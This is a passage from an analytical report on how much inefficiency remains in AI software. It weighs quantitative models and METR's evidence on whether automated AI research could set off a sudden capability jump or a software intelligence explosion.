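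Some learning methods also make it harder to use the hardware efficiently. If a mixture-of-experts design needs half the FLOPs but its extra communication lowers MFU from 40 to 25 percent, training becomes only 1.25 times faster.

#### Turning a bound into a forecast

The middle product of 220 is a rough limit, not a prediction that anyone will train the same model 220 times faster. Progress could stop well before software learns as efficiently as a brain, or continue beyond that point. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest assuming that progress is equally likely to stop at any doubling below an upper limit, so that on average it gets through half of the doublings. A limit of 100,000 is 16.6 doublings away, so the expected 8.3 doublings would bring a gain of about 320. The same assumption reduces the table's 220 to about 15.

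At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, a hundredfold improvement in learning efficiency would take 2.6 years and a 10,000-fold improvement just over five years. Both figures assume that research effort and compute for experiments keep growing as they did in the past.

### What it costs to collect the slack

An improvement is worth making only if it saves more than it costs. Beam's training took 3.2 million GPU-hours. A kernel that shortened that run by 10 percent would save about 320,000 GPU-hours, enough to pay for a team of engineers and a long automated search. On a one-day run with eight GPUs, the same kernel would save 19 GPU-hours. Software for small runs can therefore stay slow for years even when the way to speed it up is well known.

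Finding better learning methods usually takes more compute than finding better kernels, because researchers have to train models to test them. Testing on small models takes less compute, but some of the most valuable changes help much more at large scale. Suppose a method makes training 1.1 times more efficient, and a company can confirm this only with a full-size run. Each later run uses 9 percent less compute, so it takes 11 of them to save as much compute as the test used. The company might replace its methods before then.

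The need to run experiments limits how fast research moves as well as how much it yields. Forethought cites interviews in which AI researchers expected to make progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further and treats efficiency gains as a result of investment in compute, so in its model a slowdown in hardware growth slows software progress too.

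Making engineers faster speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because engineering is only part of research, which also needs compute for experiments. Greenblatt estimates in *My picture of the present in AI* that AI tools make engineers at a leading company 1.6 times as fast, but make AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

Checking an improvement can take longer than writing it. Tests or a proof can show whether a faster program still gives exactly the right output, but a changed training method produces a different model. Engineers have to compare the new model with the old one on many tasks, and a problem may appear only late in training.

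The work also loses value when the hardware changes. FlashAttention, for example, was rewritten for the H100 and again for the B200. A company that keeps its chips for three years has three years to recover the cost of a rewrite, or less if the kernel is finished late. If it uses chips from several makers, it may have to pay for a separate version for each.

Specialized code is also harder to maintain. A researcher who wants to change one operation in a fused kernel may have to rewrite the whole kernel. Until someone does, the new design runs on slower general-purpose code and may look worse than the old one even if it learns better. A company that changes its models every few months may therefore do better with an easily modified kernel that reaches 60 percent of peak than with a hard-to-modify one that reaches 75 percent.

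## Judging whether the slack could cause a sudden jump in AI capability

AI systems that can do engineers' work would make slack easier to remove, so automated researchers might remove in months what would have taken people years. According to the overhang argument, AI could then become much more capable very quickly.

### The overhang argument

The argument has four premises:

1. AI software could run and learn far more efficiently than it does now on the same chips.
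2. Automated researchers could collect much of this gain within weeks or months.
3. Efficiency turns into capability, because a company can use the freed computing power to train a better model or run more copies of an existing one.
4. The improved AI finds further gains faster than those gains become harder to find.

The first three premises imply a one-time jump. All four imply a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating even though hardware and human labor stay fixed.

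*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) traces the fourth premise, which is the oldest, to the mathematician I. J. Good. He predicted in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". In 2013, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that such an explosion would last "months or years, or days or seconds". In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was unsure about the speed but found a transition within days or weeks plausible. Forethought cites both Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but it relies on recent machine learning data and forecasts slower progress.

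Bostrom also described a hardware overhang. If the software for human-level AI arrives late, the world may already have enough chips to run a huge number of copies immediately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI researchers a company could run today. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and AI models use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. That is enough for the daily work of 20 million researchers, though the figure could be about ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than current models.

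In a software overhang, the chips are already busy, but the programs use them inefficiently. The effects of the two kinds of overhang multiply. If better software let each copy run on a fifth of the computing power, the same chips could run 100 million researchers.

### How many months of progress a one-time gain is worth

A one-time gain is easier to judge when converted into the time that ordinary progress would take to produce it:

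months = 12 × ln(gain) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly gain. At that rate, a 2.5-fold gain equals about 6 months of progress and a tenfold gain about 15 months. The table repeats the calculation for threefold and tenfold yearly gains, which are also among the published estimates.

| One-time gain | Months at 3 times a year | Months at 6 times a year | Months at 10 times a year |
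|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 25 | 15 | 12 |
| 15 | 30 | 18 | 14 |
| 220 | 59 | 36 | 28 |

The 2.5 is the maximum speedup for a training run at 40 percent MFU. The 220 is the previous section's middle estimate of the total slack, and the 15 is its middle estimate of the part that might be recovered through progress.

These are months of software progress alone. Training compute has also grown by about 4.5 times a year. If both trends continue, effective compute will grow 27-fold a year, and a tenfold efficiency gain will equal only about 8 months of total progress.

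The effect also depends on how long the gain takes, because only a gain made within a few weeks would look like a jump. If a company made a tenfold gain over a full year, on top of its usual sixfold gain, its efficiency would rise 60-fold, which is 2.3 times the normal pace on a logarithmic scale. If the extra gain were 2.5-fold instead of tenfold, the pace would rise by half.

More efficient software can increase AI capability in two ways, which take different amounts of time. A faster program for running models works on existing models as soon as engineers install it, but it only lets them run more copies and doesn't make the model smarter. Forethought assumes that doubling the number of researchers working in parallel makes software progress about 1.23 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work and compete for computing power, so ten times as many copies would only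 double the pace. A better training method can produce a smarter model, but only after a new training run.

### Whether competition has already collected the easy gains

Companies spend billions of dollars on AI chips, so they have strong reasons to remove waste from the code that uses them most. The earlier measurements suggest that they have removed much of it, especially from matrix multiplication and attention. In the RSIBench-Infra test, the four training systems could have run 1.5 to 2.7 times faster, which equals three to seven months of progress at a sixfold yearly gain. The best median speedup across all 20 systems, 1.33 times, equals about two months.

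Anthropic's training-code test, in which models have made code run about 70 times faster, supports the second premise more than the first. AI can find slack in neglected code within hours, but companies don't run their largest training jobs on such code.

Learning efficiency is different, because its fast yearly progress shows that competition has not exhausted it. But companies are already collecting this slack through those yearly gains. A jump would require automated researchers to find several years' worth of improvements at once, and most of these would have to be ideas that people could have tested but didn't. The burst of new algorithms in October 2026 shows that such ideas can go untested for decades, although those algorithms were mostly impractical.

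AI assistance before full automation also uses up some of the slack. Forethought points out that if full automation would make research 30 times as fast, slightly weaker systems may already have made it 10 times as fast and found the easiest gains. The first fully automated researchers would then start with better software and less room for improvement. A gradual rise in automation therefore makes a single jump less likely, even if total progress is just as large.

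### Why the threshold for returns is 1

The feedback loop could matter much more than any one-time gain. Each software improvement increases the amount of automated research, but each further improvement also takes more research to find. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to software R&D, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Eth and Davidson explain the threshold with an example in which progress consists of writing papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need 4.5 months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples each time while the number of researchers only doubles.

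If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.1, and so on. If this pattern continued, there would be infinitely many doublings within eight months. Physical limits would stop it, but progress might be enormous before then.

In general, one doubling of software multiplies cumulative research effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the previous one. The workforce is twice as large, which gives

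time for next doubling ÷ time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

This ratio is exactly 1 when r = 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month and that r stays constant.

| r | Each doubling takes | First five doublings | Next five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 9.9 months | 44 months |
| 1 | the same time | 5 months | 5 months |
| 1.2 | 11% less time | 4.0 months | 2.3 months |
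| 3 | 37% less time | 2.4 months | 7 days |

Even with r = 0.7, software improves 32-fold in under ten months. A burst of progress after full automation therefore requires only a fast first doubling, not an intelligence explosion.

Eth and Davidson cite Epoch AI's central estimates of r from past data: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for satisfiability solvers. They raise the range to about 1 to 4 to account for improvements these figures leave out, such as new capabilities and better post-training. They then lower it to about 0.5 to 2 because hardware grew in the past but would be fixed in this scenario. They estimate a 30 to 60 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion if hardware stays constant after full automation and nobody deliberately slows progress.

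The adjustments affect the result more than the starting estimate does. In Forethought's later paper, Davidson and Houlden also start from 1.4. They double it for improved capabilities and multiply by 1.45 for post-training, which gives about 4. They reduce this to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for methods that suit ever larger computers. They then subtract 0.5 because people will have made the easier discoveries by 2030. The result is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Leaving out either of the last two reductions would put the estimate well above the threshold, and leaving out the doubling would put it below.

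### How quickly the loop would accelerate

A value of r above 1 means that progress accelerates, but not necessarily by much. The papers example assumes that twice as many researchers work twice as fast. Forethought's model adds a second parameter, p, which is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of parallel labor doubles. The ratio between successive doubling times becomes

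2^(p × (1/r − 1))

With its middle values, r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, each doubling takes only 3.4 percent less time than the last, instead of 11 percent less. The value of r also falls as software approaches its limits. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of Forethought's range, r reaches 1 a sixth of the way there. The acceleration then ends, after a roughly 70-fold gain in training efficiency, with progress at most about 1.3 times as fast as when the loop began.

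Most of the speedup in this middle case comes from the moment of full automation. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. If research output depends equally on labor and compute, the faster thinking multiplies the pace of research by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. The extra copies multiply it by only 30^0.3, or about 2.8, because some of their work overlaps. Together, they make research about 15 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers gave similar or somewhat different figures, and Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious middle value of 8, with a range of 2 to 32.

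A year of software progress at eight times the recent pace is equivalent to four years of past AI progress overall, because the model assumes that software and compute have contributed equally. Across all its simulations, Forethought estimates about a 60 percent chance that AI makes more than three years of total progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it makes more than ten. Exceeding ten years requires favorable values for several parameters, including a distant limit on software progress.

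Chan and colleagues calculate a much stronger feedback loop from similar returns. They average estimates from three areas of AI research and find that each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

This result depends on an estimate that doubling research labor makes progress 2.6 times as fast. It would be surprising if each researcher became more productive just because there were more of them. A likely explanation is that computing power grew at the same time and the calculation includes its effect in labor's. With the same r of about 1.4 but Forethought's p of 0.3, each doubling would take 94 percent as long as the last. A tenfold acceleration would then take six years and require a trillion-fold gain in efficiency. So even if returns exceed 1, an explosion may be too slow to cause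 a sudden jump.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

These models treat research as a single quantity, so they assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

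Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks, some done by AI and the rest by human researchers. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work each unit of computing power does on them. The tasks complement one another, so doing far more of one can only partly make up for a shortage of another.

The table below shows the total research capacity that the model's formula gives for a company with 1,000 human researchers. The rows vary the number of human researchers whose work the company's chips can do.

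| AI labor, in researchers | AI can do 90% of tasks | AI can do 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| 100,000 | 68,000 | 101,000 |
| 1 million | 207,000 | 959,000 |
| Unlimited | 366,000 | 134 million |

In the first row, greater capability doesn't help because it only spreads the chips' fixed amount of work over more tasks. In the first column, better efficiency helps less and less because 1,000 people still have to do the remaining 10 percent of tasks. Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if efficiency and capability improve together, and fast enough.

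#### Estimating the two returns

To estimate the returns to efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff, using logarithms of the yearly factors. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

The 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the estimate is on both sides of the threshold.

Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon reported by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to software and the rest to compute. Tadepalli estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI do 60 percent of the work that only humans could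 do before.

The returns to capability measure how fast capability raises the limit in the table's last row. The estimate is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli fitted the distribution of long tasks to only 15 tasks of more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Real research includes projects that take months, and nobody knows whether the same pattern holds for them.

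#### What the simulations show

Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from their estimated ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws. In 37 percent, only capability improved fast enough, in 7 percent only efficiency did, and in the remaining 7 percent neither did. Tadepalli stresses that the 49 percent isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the input ranges, which Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence.

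The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. Learning it exactly would remove 45 percent of that uncertainty, while learning all the other inputs would remove 24 percent. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

The next table shows why the rate matters so much. It divides several estimates of efficiency growth by Tadepalli's growth rate for research staff.

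| Estimate of efficiency growth | Yearly factor | Returns to efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Tadepalli's weighted average | 2.5 | 1.07 |
| Pretraining compute for language models | 2.7 | 1.15 |
| Cost of running models on science questions | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Ho and colleagues' combined tests | 6 | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI's best guess for all training | 10 | 2.7 |

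The cost of running AI models is closest to the input Tadepalli's model requires, because it determines how much automated labor a fixed number of chips can supply. Tadepalli therefore gives it half the weight, although the estimate comes from a few publicly available models over a short period. The last two rows would make an explosion much more likely, but they include improvements in what AI models can do. Tadepalli's model already counts some of that improvement under capability, so using these rows for efficiency as well could count the same gain twice.

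The estimated returns to efficiency also depend on what counts as research input. If past progress depended on growing compute for experiments as well as on staff, research input grew faster than staff alone. With the adjusted growth rate that Tadepalli cites, 1.15 instead of 0.86, the estimate falls to 0.8.

Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs automated researchers. It sets no limits on compute for training or experiments, so the 49 percent would fall if such limits slow research. The model also never reaches full automation, and it leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any person, which could make an explosion more likely.

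### Limits from experiments, training runs and scale

#### Experiments need compute

A million automated researchers can propose a million experiments, but fixed hardware can run only some of them. How much these researchers speed up progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and rises as one becomes a better replacement for the other.

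Tadepalli reports that Whitfill and Wu's 2025 study of this question got opposite answers depending on how they measured compute. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted all research compute, but −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they counted compute relative to the size of a frontier experiment. The table shows what each value would mean if a company had 100 times as much research labor and the same compute. It gives labor and compute equal weight, and includes the elasticity of 1 that Forethought assumes.

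| Elasticity | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0 | none |

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If training a model like GPT-3 takes a tenth of the compute, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments of that size. Automated researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop failing runs early and choose more informative tests. They could work on methods that need little compute, such as better prompts or tools for AI agents.

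These replies don't remove the limit if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best training runs. When training becomes more efficient, a company normally uses the gain to train a more capable model with the same compute, so a frontier-scale experiment still takes the same share of the hardware. Chan and colleagues consider it unsettled whether experiments have to keep pace with the frontier like this. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so small experiments can be informative. But those predictions were about a known method, and they don't show that small runs can reveal every useful new method.

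#### Training runs take time

A large training run can last three months or more. If every generation of AI needs one before it can improve the next, software can't double every few days, even if researchers find improvements that quickly.

A company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. In Eth and Davidson's example, a 30-fold gain cuts a two-month run to a third of its length and leaves a factor of 10 for a more capable model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 percent as long as the one before, an infinite series of runs takes 20 months in total. At 75 percent, it takes eight months. Training time would therefore delay an explosion without necessarily preventing it. Davidson estimates that it would make the period between full automation and superhuman AI one to three times as long as it would otherwise be.

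Developers can also train an existing model further, which takes less time than training a new one. A jump within days is still unlikely unless most of the gain comes from running existing models differently.

#### Some gains need larger runs

Forethought lowers r from 3 to 1.7 to correct for past gains that depended on ever larger training runs. Counting only the gains that don't depend on scale would be a much larger correction, and would lower Tadepalli's estimate of the returns to efficiency to about 0.1.

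The harsher correction is probably too strong. A frontier company's fixed stock of hardware is already very large, so its researchers could still find methods that work well at that scale. Recent progress has also relied heavily on better data and post-training, which the experiments on scale dependence didn't cover.

Data could also become a limit. Chan and colleagues note that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain current progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from automatic checks. Fields such as biology may need feedback from real experiments, which is slower, so progress could speed up much more in some areas than in others.

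### Evidence of acceleration inside AI companies

The models above mostly concern fully automated research, which companies have not achieved. But AI already does part of the research, and its effect on the current pace provides some evidence.

In a July 2026 note, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated the effect of coding agents from a figure published by Anthropic. The company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code and other work contribute equally, research output per person is multiplied by the square root of 8, or 2.83. This assumes that AI doesn't speed up any other part of the work.

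Some of the extra code is probably less valuable. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same task, it falls further, to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

Research needs compute as well as labor, so Kwa cites a formula from Greenblatt that raises the researcher uplift to the power 0.55. By this formula, an uplift of 2.83 makes overall progress 1.77 times as fast, and an uplift of 2.5 makes it 1.66 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

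METR later looked for the acceleration directly in model performance. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data, including results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

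*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

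Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had been more cautious in August, saying publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of METR's assessment.

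The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, changed its predictions mainly because of METR's findings. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. A doubled pace gives about this figure if AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale. Even in their most aggressive earlier forecast, the chance of so large an effect by November 2026 was less than 4 percent. They now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

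They used several methods to reach this forecast. A straight-line extrapolation of recent progress in research judgment gives a date between July and September 2027. Extrapolating employees' estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration, gives February 2027. These methods rely on much of the same evidence from Anthropic, so their rough agreement adds less confidence than agreement among independent forecasts would.

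Kwa's and Lifland's similar figures refer to different times. For May 2026, one version of the AI Futures Project's forecast uses an AI-driven speedup of 1.2, while Kwa's method implies about 1.7. Either the volume of code exaggerated the speedup that spring, or research improvements took several months to show up in models.

This evidence makes a substantial acceleration likely, at least at Anthropic and on tasks with clear answers. It doesn't establish that returns exceed 1, because partial automation can double the pace once without causing further acceleration, and because Anthropic's human staff and research compute have also changed.

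### Telling a jump from a faster trend

Repeated measurements of how much compute a company needs to reach the same capability would best distinguish the possible outcomes. The table shows how total efficiency would rise over a year if it started growing at the sixfold yearly rate and any change began in the second quarter.

| Outcome | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months | After 12 months |
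|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 6 |
| One-time tenfold jump | 1.6 | 24 | 38 | 60 |
| Pace doubles and stays there | 1.6 | 3.8 | 9.4 | 23 |
| Pace rises by half every quarter | 1.6 | 3.1 | 8.4 | 38 |

A jump would be easy to recognize, because efficiency would rise sharply once and then go back to growing at its old rate. A jump from faster code would lower the cost of running existing models without changing their answers. If a better training method were the cause, small test runs would improve first, and a more capable model would follow months later.

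A permanently faster trend is much harder to tell from the start of an intelligence explosion. In the table, the two stay close for nine months. Measurement errors in real data would hide the difference for longer, especially when alternative analyses of the same tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. A company would also have to rule out more staff and more compute as causes before attributing continued acceleration to the feedback loop.

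Public releases are a poor guide to any of these patterns. A company that holds back several generations of models and then releases the latest one appears to make a jump, even if its internal progress was steady. New tests can also make progress look more sudden than it was, and tests that models have nearly mastered can hide a real jump.

METR's results fit the table's third row best, since they show the pace roughly doubling, with no single large step. But the faster period had lasted only about a year when METR measured it, and AI's share of the acceleration seems to have grown over that year, so the fourth row remains possible.
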